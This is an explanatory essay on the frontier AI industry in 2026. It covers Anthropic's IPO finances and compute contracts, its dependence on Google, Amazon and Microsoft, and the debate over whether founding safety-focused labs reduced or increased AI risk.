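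Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that some $80 billion of this was a paper loss, because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing. It had $131 billion on hand before the share offering.

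Anthropic employs more than 5,000 people. In the first half of 2026 it signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip company Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

DeepMind has no comparable figures because Google sells DeepMind's models through its own products, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report the models' revenue separately. In practice, Alphabet decides what resources DeepMind gets. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI.

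Members of this field also judge one another by their models, and that ranking changes faster than the financial one. In June, Axios ranked Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By late October, Mowshowitz was describing a period in which Anthropic's models had compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use, while OpenAI's new Astra model had impressed people. Still, few organisations can compete at this level, and the three labs clearly hold a disproportionate share of the field's resources.

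### Rules and the picture of the field

It is harder to show that the labs shape the field's rules, leaving aside legislation, on which they also lobby. Rivals copied ChatGPT's format within months. OpenAI has since put more effort into AI agents that automate work for customers, which takes it further into the business market where Anthropic grew. But firms in any industry copy what sells, so this is only modest evidence that the labs influence the rules.

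A better example is that all three labs keep the weights of their best models, the internal values that training produces, secret and charge for access. This protects companies that have already paid for training, since a competitor cannot take the result and sell it more cheaply. The labs can also defend the practice on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model that strangers have downloaded, but it serves their interests whether or not that argument is right.

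The labs' own account of the field favours them more plainly. Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's version in an October 2026 reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning competition in which one lab's safety practices press the others to match them. Amodei wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". Anthropic also told investors that staying at the frontier takes "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

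Together, the two claims imply that a lab has to lead to make AI safer, and has to spend enormous sums to lead. That may be true, but it is also very convenient for a leading lab to believe. Many investors evidently accept at least that leading requires such spending. More than 100 people who disagreed protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI on its own. Fligstein and McAdam would expect the powerful and the weak to disagree in this way.

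### Suppliers and owners

All three labs depend on richer companies, which might be the true incumbents. Anthropic's position is the best documented because it had to describe its contracts before selling shares. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) adds that it can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice.

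Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the payments stretch over many years and Anthropic can cancel some of them. For instance, it has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but either side can end those deals on 90 days' notice once their initial terms run out in early 2027. Elon Musk, who owns a rival lab, will then be able to withdraw capacity for which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month.

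Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might keep scarce computing capacity for their own products, or use what they learn about its business to compete with it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google's and Amazon's financing terms also reward Anthropic for growing, without either company having to give it orders. Google has promised up to $20 billion in further financing but can defer funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, and Amazon releases up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

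But Anthropic's business partners do not control its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. The business partners mainly hold shares without votes. Agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. These arrangements make it hard for a supplier to dictate strategy, but whether they will protect Anthropic's safety commitments from public shareholders is a separate question.

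Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its suppliers. It runs its models on several kinds of chip and has begun leasing equipment for its own data centres, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom, a chip company, will lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent at 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This would make Anthropic less dependent on competitors but more dependent on Broadcom.

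The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. They are building data centres based on its promises and would lose a great deal if it failed. Fligstein and McAdam distinguish a field that depends on another from two fields that depend on each other, and cloud computing and frontier AI look more like the second case. Amazon is better described as an incumbent in cloud computing with a lot of power over frontier AI than as a company that covertly controls both fields.

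Google may have a better claim to be the field's chief incumbent than the labs themselves. It owns DeepMind and competes directly with Anthropic, but it also supplies Anthropic with chips, holds shares in it and buys its models. It would profit if either DeepMind or Anthropic won.

OpenAI depends more heavily on investors. Its losses are growing, and the *Wall Street Journal* said it "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It has put off selling shares to the public until 2027. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, yet that same week worries about AI helped push the main American share indexes to seven-month lows. Because OpenAI cannot yet fund itself, it would suffer quickly if investors lost confidence.

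### Whether the field has settled

Incumbents are easiest to identify once a field has settled, but people in frontier AI had little reason to expect the ranking of labs to last. Fortune (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025 and at $965 billion by June 2026. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by less than 50% in the third, when OpenAI recovered with new models and aggressive price cuts.

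Still, most of these changes have been among the same few companies, and a field can have a fairly stable set of incumbents even when their ranking keeps changing. In the American car industry, General Motors overtook Ford in the 1920s and Chrysler did so in the 1930s, but those three companies went on dominating the industry for decades.

Chinese companies are the most serious threat to that set. Several of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. DeepSeek's release of one such model in January 2025 helped set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. Open-weight developers fit the theory's idea of a challenger well because they offer a different way of organising the field, with companies sharing their models instead of renting them out. They could also hurt the labs without overtaking them. Anthropic warned investors that it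 might have to cut its prices, and customers would have reason to demand lower prices if a free model were nearly as good. Anthropic's payments to suppliers are fixed for years, so it would have trouble cutting its costs to match.

So frontier AI has dominant firms but not yet a settlement, and those firms are much less secure than General Motors was in the 1930s.

### Where each lab stands

DeepMind belongs to an incumbent, Google, which has computing power, customers and cash. DeepMind has been in charge of Google's most advanced models since 2023, which gives Hassabis great influence over what one of the field's strongest companies builds. He keeps that influence only as long as Alphabet's management agrees, and DeepMind, though a leading division, does not set its own budget.

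OpenAI has been an incumbent since about 2023, when much larger companies began to reorganise in response to what it had done. It has since lost first place in revenue, and its weakness is financial, but it is still one of the two largest independent labs. Its recovery in the autumn of 2026 suggests that one bad spell will not end its incumbency.

Anthropic became an incumbent in frontier AI development in the first half of 2026. It has more revenue than OpenAI and has raised more money in a single share offering than any company before it. Its founders, who left OpenAI as dissenters, may still see themselves as underdogs, as Henry Ford did. However, Anthropic has held its position for less than a year and owes its suppliers more than it can pay unless it keeps growing.

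## The case for building frontier AI in order to make it safer

Anthropic's leaders think that people who fear advanced AI should help to build it, so they see the company's rise as consistent with the aims of the AI safety movement. Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He recalls entering AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research. He soon saw that the technology also carried serious risks, and had to ask himself whether to work in the field at all.

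He decided that he should, because he thought the risk depended on how developers train, test and restrict their systems, and on how governments oversee them, so a careful developer could improve the odds for everyone. Some people, he writes, instead imagine that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster.

Amodei does not number his premises, but the argument needs four:

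1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. People at the frontier can study the models that most need study, and can influence rival companies and governments.
3. Careful developers would use that position differently from careless ones.
4. The risk they remove is greater than the risk they add by speeding AI up.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

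Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs that focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

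The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more detailed version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2022, when some people in the safety movement wanted to treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He predicted that shaming AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies just behind them, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048.

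Alexander said he had made up the dates, but they show a weakness in the premise. In his example, someone else builds superintelligence four or eight years later, and researchers could use those years to make it safer. He conceded that a thirty-year gap might allow a revolution in safety techniques. So the argument works best if somebody else would have filled the lab's place at about the same time, not just eventually.

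Hassabis has given some evidence for the weaker claim. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said that if DeepMind had not worked out, he would have found a way to pursue AI "in academia or wherever". But he probably would not have gone as fast without Google's computers.

Others deny that the race has to continue. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

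Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He does want the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its limits on AI technology exports. The White House had by then taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is much less than a treaty. Alexander, too, thought an agreement with China sounded really hard. When he told AI policy specialists this, they asked whether it was harder than working out how to make a superintelligent system do what people want.

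Even if Amodei is right about 2026, it might still have been possible to slow AI down in 2010, when DeepMind was founded, or in 2021, when Anthropic was. By 2026, trillion-dollar companies had a stake in continuing, and the founders' decisions had helped to create those companies.

### Access to the most capable models

Anthropic's main scientific reason for existing, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), was that safety researchers need to work on the largest models. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Certain safety techniques also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge spot false claims. Researchers also need to learn whether a technique that works on one model will still work on a bigger one. Anthropic expected that if future models turned out to be very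 dangerous, only experiments on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

Amodei (2026) made a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. He wrote that studying the risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas the models of 2026 are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This fits the claim that researchers learn more from more capable models, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2023 document, in which Anthropic defended the need to study the frontier models of the day. The two are consistent if the early research was mainly practice for what came later, though in either case somebody has to build a potentially dangerous model before anybody can study it.

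A researcher who needs access to a frontier model may not need to found a company to get it. Amodei has promised outside evaluators, such as those at the testing group METR, the kind of access employees have. If that works, much of the research could happen without another lab. The reply is that outsiders have this access only because a company agreed to give it. Alexander wrote in 2022 that the labs funded their safety teams well and let them use the latest models because the companies liked AI safety, and he feared that open hostility would end the arrangement. Anthropic adds that research is not enough, since somebody has to build the results into products quickly. These are good reasons to want at least one sympathetic lab at the frontier, but weaker reasons to start a third.

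### Influence over rivals and governments

In its 2023 document, Anthropic wrote little about how its example would change other companies. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak asked whether, and why, other labs would take any notice of the safety research the company published.

Amodei argues that a frontier lab can make the rest of the industry safer through what he calls a "race to the top." The lab publishes its safety techniques, and competitors can adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented researchers, so other companies have to match those practices or lose staff. It also publishes detailed analyses of its models' risks, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

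His most concrete example is the competition for staff. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some particular practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

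This mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. But the explanation of why people took the jobs comes from their employer, and a rival that shows interest in a practice might only want a better recruitment pitch. Only rivals' actions can show whether they then changed how they build AI. The mechanism also works only while the best researchers care about safety and can choose among several employers.

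Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. The tension is more serious the more influence a company loses by being behind. In a footnote, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. After the White House announced an accord on superintelligence in 2026, Anthropic took a harder line, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this remark in a list of nine criticisms of the company, and by Mowshowitz's account Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. If the footnote is right, a safety-minded lab could stay slightly behind and keep much of its influence, whereas the comment implies that it has to push the frontier forward to have any.

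A lab at the frontier can also tell governments what its models can do and what rules it could accept. Amodei tries to do this in his November essay, which proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each lab, and limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. Unlike a campaigner, he can say that a leading company is prepared to accept these rules. But lawmakers have reason to be wary of advice from a company they would be regulating.

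### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A funder who accepts the argument can try to influence an existing lab. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker financed largely by Dustin Moskovitz, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response.

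Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it wanted influence. It wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on how OpenAI would use the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the science and employing top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It thought such companies would be essential for employing safety researchers and making their concerns respectable. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

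When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement between them. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which companies were important enough. The advice was therefore not independent, although OpenAI's later success suggests that the judgement was right.

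In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI did not need the money and that its real benefit from the grant was recognition as a safety project. On this view, each organization influenced the other, and Open Philanthropy may have given OpenAI more in credibility than it got back in control. Still, the money was not trivial, since $10 million a year was half of what Altman had asked Musk for in 2016.

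A participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, recalled that Altman had been inviting Karnofsky to join, not trying to sell him a seat. According to comments there, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to show what any one director changed. One commenter rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, which is surely correct, since OpenAI was more than a year old and had other funders. The grant therefore probably did little to speed up OpenAI's work, but its benefit is just as hard to establish. Both Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020, the year the grant was due to run out. To the extent that they left over safety, a board seat had not been enough to satisfy the people closest to the grant.

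### Whether careful developers would act differently

OpenAI's founders based their case mainly on the premise that they would be better stewards of AI than Google. In their founding statement, which Alexander quotes, they wrote that the damage AI could do in the wrong hands or with the wrong design was as hard to imagine as the good it could do. But Alexander pointed out that they could not claim to be preventing a race, because they had probably started one with DeepMind by founding OpenAI.

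Hassabis has imagined that researchers approaching superintelligence might stop improving their systems' performance and analyse them in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. A lab with a long lead could do this. At Stanford in 2026, however, Hassabis spoke of a ferociously competitive environment and a possible "race to the bottom", and called for regulation nimble enough to keep up.

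Anthropic can point to its decision not to release the first version of its Claude model, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead. It released Claude only after other public models had come closer to matching it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by a few months at most. This suggests that a careful lab does behave differently but that a rival may soon cancel out the effect, although the rival in this case was also founded by people worried about AI.

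Anthropic has also made promises about its future conduct. In 2023 it wrote that if safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and warn the world, so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Its legal form gives it some room to keep such promises. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

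Critics answer that incentives will outweigh good intentions. Matuschak complained that the 2023 document did not discuss incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate. A critic whose argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, says Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier. Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

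Amodei replies with a list of decisions that cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's November essay offers a small test of the premise. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every lab. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless.

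Amodei calls the delay a first small step and an experiment. A company concerned only with speed would have no reason to do it. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. Anthropic will slow down a little on its own and considerably more if everyone else has to, which is roughly what one would expect of a careful company that also intends to stay ahead.

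### Weighing the gain against the added speed

The last premise is a comparison, which is easier to examine in symbols. Let *q* be the probability that someone else would have filled a lab's place at the same time. Let *a* be the risk the lab adds by speeding up AI development if nobody else would have filled its place, and let *b* be the risk it removes by having careful people there. Both *a* and *b* are measured in percentage points of the probability of a catastrophe.

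With probability *q* the lab adds no speed, because AI would have advanced just as fast without it. With probability 1 − *q* it adds *a*. The expected added risk is therefore (1 − *q*)*a*, and founding the lab makes the world safer if

*b* > (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose that *a* is 5 points and *b* is 1 point. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

| Value of *q* | Risk added by speed | Risk removed by care | Net effect of founding the lab |
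|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points safer |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 1 point | 1.5 points more dangerous |

Two people could agree about how dangerous speed is and how much good careful developers do, and still disagree about whether to found a lab, because they estimate *q* differently. With these numbers, the answer changes at *q* = 0.8. In general the threshold is 1 − *b*/*a*, so the more harm speed does compared with the good that care does, the more certain a founder has to be that somebody else was about to do the same thing. The best evidence on *q* is the history of what rivals were already building.

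The rule oversimplifies in three ways. A careful lab that replaces a careless one probably removes more risk than a careful lab that joins the field, so *b* is likely to be larger when someone else would have stepped in. "At the same time" is also too strict. If a rival would have arrived a year later, the lab adds a year's worth of speed, which is more than zero but less than *a*. The rule also leaves out the benefits of AI. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who values such benefits enough might accept a little more risk to get them sooner.

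The main objection to the premise is that *a* may be very large. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei's own case for slowing down also seems to support this objection. He wrote in September 2026 that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If one year can make that much difference, a lab that brought powerful AI forward by a year may have done a great deal of harm.

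Amodei could answer that a year is more useful now than it was in 2021 or 2023, since researchers finally have models worth studying. On that view, recent acceleration does much more harm than early acceleration did. This is a reasonable reply about laboratory research, but it does less to answer the concern about governments, which could have used the earlier years to write laws and negotiate with each other whether or not the models of the time were interesting. Amodei accepts that more time for public deliberation would be good.

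The rule also gives different answers to people in different positions. An engineer considering a job at a lab with 5,000 employees can reasonably assume that someone else would take it, so *q* is close to 1 and even a small contribution to safety seems to justify accepting. Thousands of people can each reason this way correctly about their own job, but together they give the lab the staff it needs to advance the frontier, and none of their calculations includes that effect.

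## The case that the safety-minded labs made the danger worse

Jacob Coxon spent three years helping to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he challenged engineers who stay in such jobs because they think someone else would replace them. He asked whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the number of views of Coxon's first post at 169 million.

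Coxon shares the fears that Anthropic's founders had. In the posts, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes, he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called entering that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat).

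His account is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than of anything the company did wrong. He had worked there for only four months, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it to, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He had little to gain financially, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

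People who share Coxon's fear make three claims against the labs, often without separating them: that the labs sped up dangerous work, that a reputation for safety made the work respectable and attracted people and money, and that having friends in the labs made the safety movement reluctant to call for a halt. Someone could accept one claim and reject the others. For instance, if a rival would have built the same models just as soon, the labs didn't speed up the work, but they could still have made the public less alarmed than it should have been.

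### Speeding up dangerous work

In a 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, made the fullest case against Anthropic's leading researchers. He wrote that from the start they "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". He said the essay was one-sided because Anthropic's staff were already arguing the other side well.

Ellen argues that the group around Dario Amodei sped up AI in three ways. At OpenAI, they trained far larger language models than anyone had before. They also published what they learned, including "scaling laws", which let a developer predict how much a model will improve if it is made larger or trained with more data and computing power. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-laws paper. Finally, they founded Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI to build more capable models.

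Amodei had a safety reason for the first step. He wanted OpenAI to get well ahead and then hold its model back while researchers made it safe. Ellen objects that this plan depended on OpenAI's leaders waiting, but they put GPT-3 on sale within months. Each paper and release also showed competitors what to copy, which shortened the lead that was supposed to give researchers that time.

The argument depends on the premise that nobody else would have done the same thing at about the same time. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If it was only a few months, most of the argument fails.

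Defenders of the labs reply that, even if the figure is large, building sooner lets AI progress in smaller steps. If researchers had held back for a decade while chips kept getting cheaper, the first company to try could have jumped from a small model to an enormous one, leaving no time to study anything in between. People in the field call the computing capacity left unused during such a delay a "hardware overhang", and building sooner uses it up. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, has said that this effect looks real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier.

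Ellen answers that the supply of chips isn't fixed. When labs buy more chips, Nvidia makes more and Microsoft builds more data centres. A reckless company can also use the overhang argument as easily as a careful one. Altman cited the overhang as a reason to move early, then asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to pay for a huge expansion of chip manufacturing.

Christiano's reply seems reasonable for the years around 2019, when even large models ran on a few dozen chips and there was plenty of spare hardware to use up. It does little to justify speed now, because a company that commits to $895 billion of computing, as Anthropic has, is adding to the world's stock of hardware.

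### Making the work respectable

A company that warns about extinction and employs people to prevent it can look like a responsible place to build AI. People who would never work for or invest in an ordinary AI company might make an exception for it. Ellen thinks published safety research adds to this impression, because it implies that safety will catch up with the company's work on making its models more powerful. He borrows the term "tractability-washing" for this. He would rather people at Meta who were openly enthusiastic about AI had built the GPT models, since then "we could at least know where we stand".

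Two former employees joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and both helped make its models more capable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024, largely in the belief that Anthropic's people understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh worked on training models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. Coxon moved from OpenAI partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, and he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

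However, Coxon's case supports a weaker claim than the critics need. Their charge depends on recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, but he had been doing the same kind of work at OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation moved him from one lab to another without adding anyone to the field.

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Anthropic's safety pitch had persuaded effective altruists and rationalists, a community that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing, to provide most of the $580 million the company had just raised. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then a prominent effective altruist, supplied $500 million of it in exchange for non-voting shares.

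Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says critics are wrong to imply that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He does accept a subtler criticism based on functional decision theory, which says a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way. One investor's refusal may change nothing, but if every investor with the same fears refused, that might make a difference. Wei Dai, another member of the community, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, largely because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn has said that this worry made him hesitate too, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he invested.

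But the race to the top that Amodei describes also depends on Anthropic's reputation, since recruits can't choose the company for its safety practices unless they have heard of them. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

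The two sides agree that the reputation attracts people. If those people would have built AI anyway, it is probably better that they do it at a lab with a strong safety team. If they would have become professors or campaigners, Anthropic has recruited potential critics to build AI. Both must have happened, and two resignation letters aren't enough to tell which was more common.

### Discouraging calls for a halt

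Alexander compared the AI safety movement to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil executives and environmental activists went to the same parties. He wrote that the movement's members, besides failing to fight AI companies, "keep creating them and leading investment in them". He asked whether the movement should turn against the labs and judged the case for doing so "pretty slim".

Some of his reasons support the critics' case. He feared losing the safety teams and model access, and he also hoped that friendly companies would help draft regulation or agree to slow down near the end. A movement without allies in the labs would have had none of this to lose, so the alliance itself created some of the best reasons for continuing it, whether or not it was making anyone safer.

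Alexander also feared that a campaign to stop AI research would make the researchers see the safety movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and the movement needed to recruit them, so it would have had reason to be cautious even if its members had never founded a lab.

The claim also assumes that a more independent movement would have called for a halt and that somebody would have listened. But Alexander writes in his essay that when he asked AI policy specialists what the plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. Without a plan, the movement might have stayed quiet even if it had been more independent.

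The best reply is that people inside the labs make the warnings believable. Jan Leike's similar message on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views. paddo argues that Coxon's drew so many more because current lab employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes him as believing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If everyone with such fears had refused to work at a lab, nobody there could have confirmed what Coxon wrote.

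More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs also signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). But most insiders want to slow the race rather than halt it. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", yet he rejects even the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon thinks may prove necessary. To paddo, this shows that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.

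By November 2026, when critics of Anthropic issued a public statement against it, the movement was no longer united behind the labs. If the movement's alliance with the labs delayed calls for a halt, it did so mainly when the companies were smaller and easier to stop.

### Whether any company could have done it safely

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic began with a sincere and reasonable premise and then drifted. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable. Then they planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later they came to think that pushing it forward was desirable.

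Zarkesh explains the drift without assuming that anyone was greedy or dishonest. If employees believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify each compromise that keeps it there, and they demand a very strong case for any decision that might leave it behind. This makes it hard to defend the founding and condemn only the later conduct, because the founders' reason for starting the company also made the compromises look right.

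Ellen thinks founding the company was a mistake no matter who ran it, because he doubts that anyone can control artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe, in time or ever. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence built with anything like current methods in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their view, a careful lab that succeeds is just as deadly as a careless one. Coxon concluded only that no company can currently be trusted to build AI that performs a broad range of tasks better than people, which leaves open whether one could be trusted under different conditions.

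In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than the competition. He is sure that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Someone could therefore share his view of the danger without condemning the founders for starting a lab.

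Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if they aren't solvable that way. Time also matters. CA23 believes Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the plan would fail even on a fairly optimistic view of the problem, unless alignment is already nearly solved by then.

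### What the founders could have done instead

Ellen argues that once Amodei's group saw GPT-1, OpenAI's small first version, they should have refused to build larger models, then looked for allies and used any tactic they could to stop others from building them. They were free to refuse, though Ellen accepts that they would have had to leave OpenAI sooner. Ellen compares them to Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out over a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Gebru's example is not encouraging, since Google went on to build such models. Amodei's group had more leverage, because OpenAI depended on them for the work that was attracting investors. But Ilya Sutskever and others who wanted larger models would have stayed.

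Amodei presents Anthropic's course as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it too fast. Zarkesh's history suggests a different middle way, in which Anthropic would have kept to its earlier plan of staying near the frontier without advancing it. The founders could have done this all along, though with less revenue and somewhat less influence. They would find this alternative the hardest to dismiss, because they had once chosen it.

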